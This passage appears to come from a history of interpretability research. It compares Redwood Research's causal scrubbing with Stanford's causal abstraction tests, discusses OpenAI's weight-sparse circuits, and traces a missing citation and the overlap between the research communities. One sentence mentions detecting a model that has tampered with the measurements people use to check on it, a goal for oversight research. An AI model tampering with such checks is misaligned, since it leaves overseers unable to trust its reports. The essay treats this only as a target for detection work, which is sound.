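The last revision accounted for cases where the previous-token head attends to some other token. In "I've", for example, it tends to skip the apostrophe. The researchers sorted tokens into "typical" and "atypical" with a short list of rules about quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops. The rules were crude, because atypical tokens change the head's behaviour in different ways, but they raised the score to 89%.

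The hypotheses in this study specify which connections matter and, in places, which positions they read from, but they don't name a feature for each node. Every node in the high-level model passes on its whole input, so the hypotheses claim only that the missing connections don't matter. A score of 86% therefore shows that the researchers had found most of the important routes through the network, not that they had a readable algorithm for what happens along those routes.

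Some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads guessed roughly the right range for the 35% figure when they heard the experiment described. Redwood Research thought that finding such a precise hypothesis would have been much harder without a systematic test.

One of Redwood's authors later gave figures of about 20% for the induction explanation and 50% for the parentheses explanation, which are lower than most of these scores. The author didn't say which versions or datasets the figures came from, or explain the difference. The induction study reports that its hypotheses recover less of the loss on all tokens than on the selected ones, but nothing connects that finding to the 20% figure.

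### Stanford's experiments on language models

The 2020 experiment on negation found partial agreement between BERT and a short algorithm. Stanford's 2021 paper used harder sentences, which also contained adjectives, adverbs, and quantifiers such as "every" and "some". The algorithm has to work through these sentences in stages. For example, "tall child" implies "child", but "every" reverses the direction of the inference, so "every child ran" implies "every tall child ran". The high-level model has a variable for the relation between each pair of matching phrases.

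The researchers compared a network based on BERT, which did well on the task, with a simpler network that did worse. The effects of swaps in the BERT-based network matched parts of the algorithm, while the simpler network showed no such structure. This was good evidence that the better network's success had something to do with the structure of the sentences, but not that it carried out the full algorithm, since only some of the variables had a match. Stanford AI Lab also reports a network that answers every question correctly but has an imperfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

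In 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* applied the approach to Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters that follows written instructions. Alpaca had to say whether a price fell within a given range, such as whether $5.20 lies between $3.00 and $8.00. The researchers tested four algorithms:

| Algorithm | What its intermediate variables hold |
|---|---|
| Lower bound only | Whether the price is at least the lower bound |
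| Both bounds | Whether the price is at least the lower bound, and whether it is at most the upper bound |
| Midpoint | How far the price is from the middle of the range |
| Range | The two bounds, stored together |

All four algorithms give the correct answer for every price, so the researchers could not tell them apart from Alpaca's answers alone. Using distributed alignment search, they found places in the network where swaps agreed closely with the first two algorithms, but the other two did noticeably worse. They concluded that Alpaca solves the task with two yes-or-no variables, one for each bound. The learned alignment still worked when they changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions.

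Sutter and colleagues later found that a powerful enough alignment could fit an algorithm to an untrained network, so high scores like these call for caution. But the comparison between the algorithms is more convincing than any single score. The researchers trained the same kind of alignment for each algorithm, and an alignment that was doing the task by itself would probably have raised the midpoint algorithm's score too.

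### Why the scores have no common scale

These results don't show whether Stanford's explanations were better or worse than Redwood's, because loss recovered and IIA measure different things. The Stanford researchers also searched for the alignment that gave the best agreement, and in Alpaca they tested only one or two intermediate variables. Redwood's final hypothesis for the parentheses network covers three heads and much of what feeds into them, all at once.

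Even Redwood's two studies use different scales. In the parentheses study, the scale runs from a loss of 4.30 down to almost zero. In the induction study, it spans only 0.053, because 0% is the loss of a model that still has all its other heads. Testing the simple induction account raised the loss by about 0.034, which lowered its score by 65 points. The same increase in the parentheses study would have lowered the score by less than one point. The 35% for induction heads and the 72% for parentheses therefore don't show which explanation was closer to the truth.

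The groups also responded differently to low scores. Stanford's researchers saw a poor alignment as one possible cause and developed better ways to search for alignments. Redwood's researchers first revised their explanations, and later came to doubt that anyone would find good ones for larger networks. Researchers who keep searching may eventually find an alignment that fits by accident, but if they stop, they may miss a simple explanation that does exist.

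### Redwood leaves interpretability

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, it expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work, but it stopped doing that work within months. In a retrospective under the post, co-author Buck Shlegeris called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution whose main product was negative results. He wrote, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations," and was glad that the results had led the team to abandon interpretability.

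Shlegeris thought the experiments had shown that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had described. The team had also applied the method to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, with results he called mediocre. He believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and that interpretability research wouldn't be able to produce one. If so, there was little point in measuring faithfulness precisely. He wanted researchers to show that techniques that use a network's internals help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check on it.

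He gave several reasons why few others had adopted causal scrubbing. It was annoying to implement, and people had little incentive to get it working because it made their explanations look bad (accurately, in his view). He also thought that interpretability researchers didn't focus much on checking faithfulness, and that Redwood had failed to persuade many of them that a low score meant an explanation was importantly wrong.

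Another co-author, apparently Lawrence Chan, replied that he agreed with the overall assessment but pointed to several uses of the method. He had used a separate implementation to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and found that they held up quite well. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper. He described the method as decently successful on many toy or tiny models, and agreed that one reason it had not been adopted more widely was that explanations kept turning out to be unfaithful or incomplete when tested.

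These successes show that a good explanation can pass causal scrubbing. If the test rejected every explanation, low scores would reflect the test more than the explanations. But the successes all come from very small networks, so they are consistent with both Shlegeris's view and Chan's. When the post first appeared, another commenter worried that the method was too strict about what counts as a real circuit.

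The scores alone don't support a conclusion as strong as Shlegeris's. They show that particular explanations of a few networks were incomplete, and in the induction study a few revisions recovered most of what was missing. His pessimism also rests on a judgement about how explanations will scale. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* includes a similar but more hesitant opening statement, which says that current work is far from useful and can't explain much of models' performance, but allows that a new field can become useful slowly.

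### Networks trained to be easier to explain

In OpenAI's 2025 study of weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues trained networks that should be simpler to explain, rather than looking for better explanations of ordinary ones. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to a great many others. In the sparsest of OpenAI's models, training forced all but about one in a thousand weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

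The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task on its own with a loss of at most 0.15. At any loss, the circuits it found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The researchers then spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out what every part did.

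One of these circuits closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by fixing every node outside it at that node's average activation over the training data. The circuits still did their tasks. Performance fell sharply when the researchers instead fixed only the few nodes in the circuit.

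Redwood's three objections to averages all apply here to some extent. Only about a quarter of activations in OpenAI's models can be nonzero, so a node is especially unlikely to take its average value on real data.

Redwood also warned that fixing a node at its average can improve the score by accident. OpenAI expects this to be rare, but the algorithm searches for nodes it can fix at their averages without raising the loss, so it will tend to find the rare cases where doing so helps. A circuit could then depend on constants that happen to correct its mistakes. Rarity would be a better answer to Redwood's concern if someone had chosen the circuit beforehand.

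The last objection was that holding the nodes outside the circuit constant may make the circuit look more reliable than it is. In normal use, those nodes vary from input to input and may interfere with the circuit, and fixing them removes this interference. The second OpenAI experiment partly eases Redwood's related worry about backups, because no backup made up for the loss of the circuit.

OpenAI's choice is in one respect more demanding than causal scrubbing on the same task would be. In the string-closing circuit, the attention head needs a positive query at the final position to find the quotation mark, and this query is the same for every prompt in the task. Replacing it with the query from another prompt would change nothing, so causal scrubbing could fail to show that it matters. OpenAI's test replaces it with its average over all Python code, which might be quite different, so the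 test can reveal that the circuit needs it.

The best evidence for one of the explanations was a correct prediction about new inputs. A circuit for closing nested lists detects each open bracket, averages the result over all the preceding tokens, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Redwood's network tracked the share of open parentheses in a similar way. The weakness of this method is that one open bracket among five tokens gives the same average as two among ten. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would therefore cause the model to make a mistake, and it did, even with the full network running. Long nested lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

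Redwood had proposed judging explanations by whether they help people construct inputs that fool a network, and this explanation does. The result doesn't depend on replacing the missing nodes with averages or anything else. It supports the explanation's central claim about averaging but can't confirm every connection in the circuit.

Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and OpenAI's researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. To explain existing models, they tried training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. Early results were promising, but the resulting explanation is primarily of the sparse network, and whether it also applies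 to the ordinary one depends on how accurately the bridges translate.

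## What passed between Redwood and Stanford, and what it shows about safety organisations and universities

Redwood's researchers knew Stanford's papers before they wrote up causal scrubbing. One of them said so in a 2023 forum comment, adding that the team seemed to have forgotten to cite the work. Most of the contact between the two groups took place in public, in comments, acknowledgements, talks and joint papers, so it can be followed fairly closely.

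### A reader makes the connection

The connection first came up in the comments under Redwood Research's post, where a reader wrote that causal scrubbing seemed very similar to recent work from Stanford AI Lab. Someone replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm" that addressed a related problem. Another commenter, apparently Erik Jenner, disagreed. He thought both methods treated an explanation as a causal graph with a map to the network, used it to predict the effects of swapping activations, and then made the swaps to check. He saw four differences, which looked to him like different implementations of the same idea. He asked people to correct him if he had missed something, because he was working on a third method that increasingly resembled the other two.

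| Difference on the list | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Stanford's explanation has the same kind of output as the network, while Redwood's can have a simpler one | The commenter pointed out that an extra step could simplify the network's output to match |
| Stanford's score is the largest set of inputs on which the explanation never fails, while Redwood's is an average | Stanford adopted other scores, but the two groups still measured success differently |
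| Stanford's swaps can change the values in the explanation | Still a difference |
| Stanford makes one swap at a time, while Redwood makes them all together | A January 2023 paper from Geiger's group allowed several at once |

After the January paper came out, someone else in the thread argued that the only remaining difference was the one about changing values. The list's author mostly agreed, but he had also realised that the list left out treeification, which lets causal scrubbing do things that ordinary swaps can't. He now thought the two methods' interventions differed more than he had first believed, but he stood by his main conclusion and thought it plausible that the differences rarely affected which explanations passed.

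The January paper was *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), the first version of the journal paper *Causal Abstraction*. It came out about a month after Redwood's post and does not list causal scrubbing among the methods its theory covers. Redwood's work therefore probably did not influence the move to several swaps at once.

### Casper's criticism of safety researchers

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, discussed the wider problem in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023). He argued that the people who study interpretability for AI safety formed a small community, held together by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum, and that they had reinvented or renamed a lot of other researchers' work. He had often heard members advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. Some members also divided the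 field into "mechanistic" and "traditional" interpretability, and used "traditional" disparagingly. In a survey Casper co-wrote, only four of the 21 subsections consisted largely of work from this community.

His most detailed example concerned neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Safety researchers called such neurons "polysemantic" and used "superposition" for the way a network represents many features in the same neurons. Casper traced the problem to a 2012 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who called it "entanglement", and noted that a large literature had followed. He thought the new terms had cut off one generation of researchers from another. He acknowledged that a later paper from the safety side discussed the earlier work much more thoroughly.

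Casper called causal scrubbing an exciting way to check hypotheses, and did not call it a reinvention. He worried mainly about where the hypotheses would come from. Some researchers had looked for parts of a network that they could scrub away without harm. Casper regarded this as a form of compression, which may leave a smaller network that does the task without revealing any meaningful mechanism. He pointed to an experiment in which researchers "trained" networks with random weights just by deleting the weights that hurt performance. When a commenter asked why such a network shouldn't generalise, he conceded that it might.

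His discussion of causal scrubbing doesn't mention the Stanford papers, although they would have suited his argument. A commenter, who admitted to not having looked very closely, described the work of Geiger, Icard and Potts as closely related and wondered whether this was another case of duplicated effort. The Redwood researcher answered that the team had been "quite familiar" with the Stanford work before writing the post and thought it importantly different from causal scrubbing. The researcher hoped that a forthcoming paper would include the missing citation.

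Other readers objected to Casper's argument as a whole. One pointed out that scientific groups often use different names for the same thing, and that their different perspectives can help. This reader thought a charge of reinvention needed either an older paper that made the same points with much the same experiments or a specific case of avoidable confusion. Another reader defended reinvention itself, arguing that nobody sees all the consequences of what they already know, and that working something out again teaches people how to work things out. Casper accepted that reframing an old idea can be productive, but he didn't see what anyone had gained from it in the cases he described. He wrote that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him.

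Several readers had seen the same pattern in other areas. One thought that alignment researchers' knowledge of causality had largely stopped at a 2008 textbook by Judea Pearl. If so, they would have missed all the theory behind Stanford's method, which began to appear in 2014. The same reader mentioned finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for reasoning about causes without choosing the variables in advance. The reader had never seen a post on finite factored sets that mentioned academic work on the same question. Someone replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's theory and was deliberately extending it. Causal scrubbing had been defended in a similar way, on the grounds that Redwood's researchers knew the older work and were doing something different.

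### What the missing citation shows

The original post leaves unclear whether the team knew of Stanford's papers, but the Redwood researcher's answer confirms that it did. "Before writing the post" could mean before the team designed causal scrubbing or shortly before it published, so the answer doesn't show whether the papers influenced the design.

The best evidence on that point is *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, June 2023), which describes the approaches as having developed "mostly independently". Adrià Garriga-Alonso had also co-written causal scrubbing, and the three thanked Geiger and Lawrence Chan, another of its co-authors, for discussions and feedback. People from both sides therefore had a chance to object to this description. "Mostly" leaves room for some influence, but nothing suggests that Redwood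 took its algorithm from Stanford.

Many people missed the omission. The earlier draft by Chan and colleagues doesn't mention the Stanford work either, and in the draft and the final post together, the authors thanked eight named people, including Casper, and "many others" for feedback. A referee at a conference on causality or language would quite likely have asked about the Stanford papers. Instead, a reader asked on the forum, and the discussion that followed was probably more useful than a typical referee's report. Within about six months, it led to a detailed comparison that found faults in both methods. By contrast, the journal that received *Causal Abstraction* in January 2023 published it in May 2025.

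The forum was worse at correcting the record. It published the post without requiring revisions, and Redwood Research asks readers to cite this 2022 version, which mentions Stanford's papers only in the comments. Someone who reads only the main text will not learn that a closely related method already existed.

### Different names for one operation

Stanford's researchers wrote about interchange interventions and Redwood's about resampling ablations, which made it harder for readers of one group's work to find the other's. A reader of Redwood's post who was compiling a glossary of the field used a third name, "random ablation", in a draft entry on causal scrubbing. The glossary writer called the exact algorithm convoluted and referred confused readers to Redwood's 100-page document. Nothing in the entry would have led them to Stanford's papers.

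Geiger translated between the vocabularies when he spoke to safety researchers. In December 2023 he gave a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, at an event hosted by FAR AI, an AI safety organisation. He told the audience they might know interchange interventions as activation patching. He then distinguished these interventions from steering, which pushes a network's activations in a chosen direction, and from small random disturbances.

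These differences in wording can't explain why Redwood left out the citation, because its researchers had already made the connection. Without the citation, readers who came across causal scrubbing first and wanted to know whether anyone had tried something similar would have had to guess which words to search for.

### What "mechanistic interpretability" refers to

The name of the field caused a related problem. In a 2024 paper called *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe argued that "mechanistic interpretability" often identifies a community as well as a kind of research. Geiger, in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the four meanings they distinguish:

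| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Understanding networks through their causal mechanisms | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Cultural | AI safety researchers with philosophical reasons for studying interpretability | AI researchers with an interest in model internals |

Redwood's work on causal scrubbing fits all four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". Stanford's first experiments fit both technical meanings and the broad cultural one, but not the narrow cultural one, because they came from questions about language and cognition. A safety researcher using the narrow cultural meaning could have surveyed the field in 2022 and left out Stanford entirely, even though Stanford's work was closer to causal scrubbing than most of the work the survey would have included.

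*Causal Abstraction* responds to Saphra and Wiegreffe in a footnote. It accepts that the term often signals a cultural identity within the alignment community, but prefers the narrow technical meaning and "embraces" the idea that causality is central to the field. It cites several papers as examples of the cultural identity, including the indirect-object study that inspired causal scrubbing. Its examples of causal analysis include three of Geiger's own papers. The indirect-object researchers also tested their explanation by replacing activations, so method alone doesn't explain which list each paper is on.

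The technical meaning gives Stanford's researchers a strong claim to the field's name, and they used it. The January 2023 version of the paper had "Faithful Model Interpretation" in its title, and the 2025 version calls causal abstraction a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In his 2023 talk, Geiger offered the "hot take" that everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within causal abstraction. The journal paper argues for this view method by method, and adds causal scrubbing and path patching, both from Redwood, to the list.

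By 2026 at least one of the Stanford researchers saw the main division as one between methods. In June of that year Christopher Potts posted *Methodological disaster zone*, a song about a feud between researchers who use causal methods and those who use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many separate features. The song accuses the sparse autoencoder camp of forgetting who had the idea first, and predicts that causal methods will win. It also mentions a "LessWrong blog fight"; LessWrong is a forum where Redwood had also posted causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing would be on Potts's side, even though it came from the community he was making fun of.

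### Where the people went

Redwood gave up interpretability a few months after publishing causal scrubbing, so the two organisations had little time to work together. Individual researchers had more. In January 2025 many of them signed the same overview of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which lists where they worked by then:

| Researcher | Earlier part in this history | Affiliation in January 2025 |
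|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill | Author of causal scrubbing | Apollo Research |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Author of causal scrubbing and of the 2023 comparison | FAR AI |
| Arthur Conmy | Author of the indirect-object study | Google DeepMind |
| Neel Nanda | Gave feedback on causal scrubbing | Google DeepMind |
| Stephen Casper | Gave feedback on causal scrubbing and wrote the critique | MIT |
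| Atticus Geiger | First author of Stanford's main papers | Pr(AI)²R |

Only Casper was at a university. Four of the journal paper's eleven authors gave their affiliation as Pr(AI)²R, a research group outside Stanford. FAR AI, which employed Garriga-Alonso, had hosted Geiger's 2023 talk. Its website also has his 2024 talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, on how well current methods predict, control and explain models. By 2026 Geiger was affiliated with the interpretability company Goodfire and was still publishing with Stanford researchers, including on the method that sorts inputs by whether a hypothesis works on them.

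Some of the people who disagreed soon worked together. Jenner thought one of the replies under Redwood's post was wrong, and half a year later he published the comparison with one of Redwood's authors. Geiger helped write a reply to the paper on subspace patching and then became one of its co-authors. Surveys published in 2026 present causal scrubbing and causal abstraction side by side.

All this makes it hard to treat Redwood and Stanford as separate research communities. In 2022 it was reasonable to describe Redwood as a safety nonprofit and the Stanford group as a university laboratory. Three years later, many of the same people were moving between nonprofits, companies and universities, and writing papers together.

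### Avoidable duplication

Redwood arguably repeated some of Stanford's work. Both methods use the same form of explanation and test it with the same kind of swap, and the Stanford papers had been public for a year or more. If Redwood had presented causal scrubbing as a variation on Stanford's test and set out the differences, readers would not have had to work out the relationship themselves.

But Redwood repeated fairly little work. Swapping an activation is a simple operation, which the field had several names for. Most of the effort probably went into the recursive algorithm, the software and the long series of tests on two networks, and Stanford had no equivalent of these. Reading more would not have helped, since the team had read the papers. But it could easily have explained how the two methods differed when it published.

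There was clearer duplication among people who wanted to use causal scrubbing. A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether there was an open-source version. There wasn't one yet, so another reader wrote a limited one over a weekend. Redwood later released its code, but one reply advised people to write their own because Redwood's software would probably be more trouble than it was worth. This duplication had nothing to do with the boundary between universities and safety organisations.

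The case therefore only weakly supports the general claim that safety organisations waste effort by ignoring academic research, because it shows a group failing to credit work it knew about. Casper's other examples are more relevant to the claim, but he chose them to make his point, and his readers disputed several. Better evidence would be a project whose members didn't know about an earlier result and would have changed their plans if they had.

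### Confirmation from separate starting points

Stanford began with theories of language and causation, and Redwood with ablation experiments and ARC's work on informal arguments. Both concluded that researchers should test an explanation by replacing a network's activations with those it produces on other inputs. If the efforts were "mostly" independent, as Jenner and colleagues put it, this agreement is some evidence that the idea doesn't depend on one group's assumptions.

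It does not count for much, though. Both groups were working with systems in which an experimenter can overwrite any value, and both knew of earlier research that had done so. Taking the replacement value from another input is an obvious thing to try. Redwood also knew Stanford's papers by the time it published, so its decision to go ahead was not entirely independent.

The agreement is also about how to design a test, not about what the test found. Redwood's published studies covered a parentheses checker and a two-layer language model, while Stanford's covered BERT and Alpaca. If both had tested the same explanation of the same network, matching results would have been useful confirmation, and conflicting results might have been even more informative.

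The separation may have had a different benefit. Because the two methods were built differently, the 2023 comparison could use each to expose weaknesses in the other. It showed that single swaps can miss a badly wrong explanation and that averaging can hide errors. A single group might have settled on one design early and never noticed its weaknesses. But these problems were revealed by comparing the methods, which could have happened sooner if Redwood's post had discussed Stanford's. We can't tell from one case whether separate groups usually find more mistakes than they would by working together.

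### Different tools for different aims

Redwood's explanation was that it had built something different, and much of the evidence supports this. Redwood wanted a single mechanical score for a whole explanation, so it made all the permitted swaps in one run. Stanford wanted to know whether a network had learned a particular algorithm, so it had good reason to make swaps that should change the answer. The two tests can also give opposite results, which would be strange if they were the same method.

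Jenner and colleagues were less convinced that the aims explain the differences. Redwood mostly checked hypotheses, while Stanford also trained networks to have a chosen structure, but they considered this largely a historical accident because either method could serve both purposes. In a section giving his personal views, Jenner said the same of the specific algorithms and suggested that researchers could recombine their parts. For example, a researcher can treeify the network and still score each input separately. The aims therefore explain some of the design choices, and habit or chance may explain the rest.

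This still seems the best explanation of why Redwood developed its own method when it knew about Stanford's. It doesn't excuse the missing citation, because a team that considers its work importantly different has more reason to explain how. The case supports only a limited general lesson, which is that similar methods from a safety organisation and a university don't by themselves prove that effort was wasted.

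A single example cannot show how often such pairs involve wasted work, and this one was not chosen at random. People noticed it because the methods looked alike and both groups' work was easy to find online. Overlaps that nobody noticed may have wasted more work, since nobody pointed them out in the comments. A fair estimate would require choosing a set of projects without knowing how they turned out, then asking the researchers what they had read and when.
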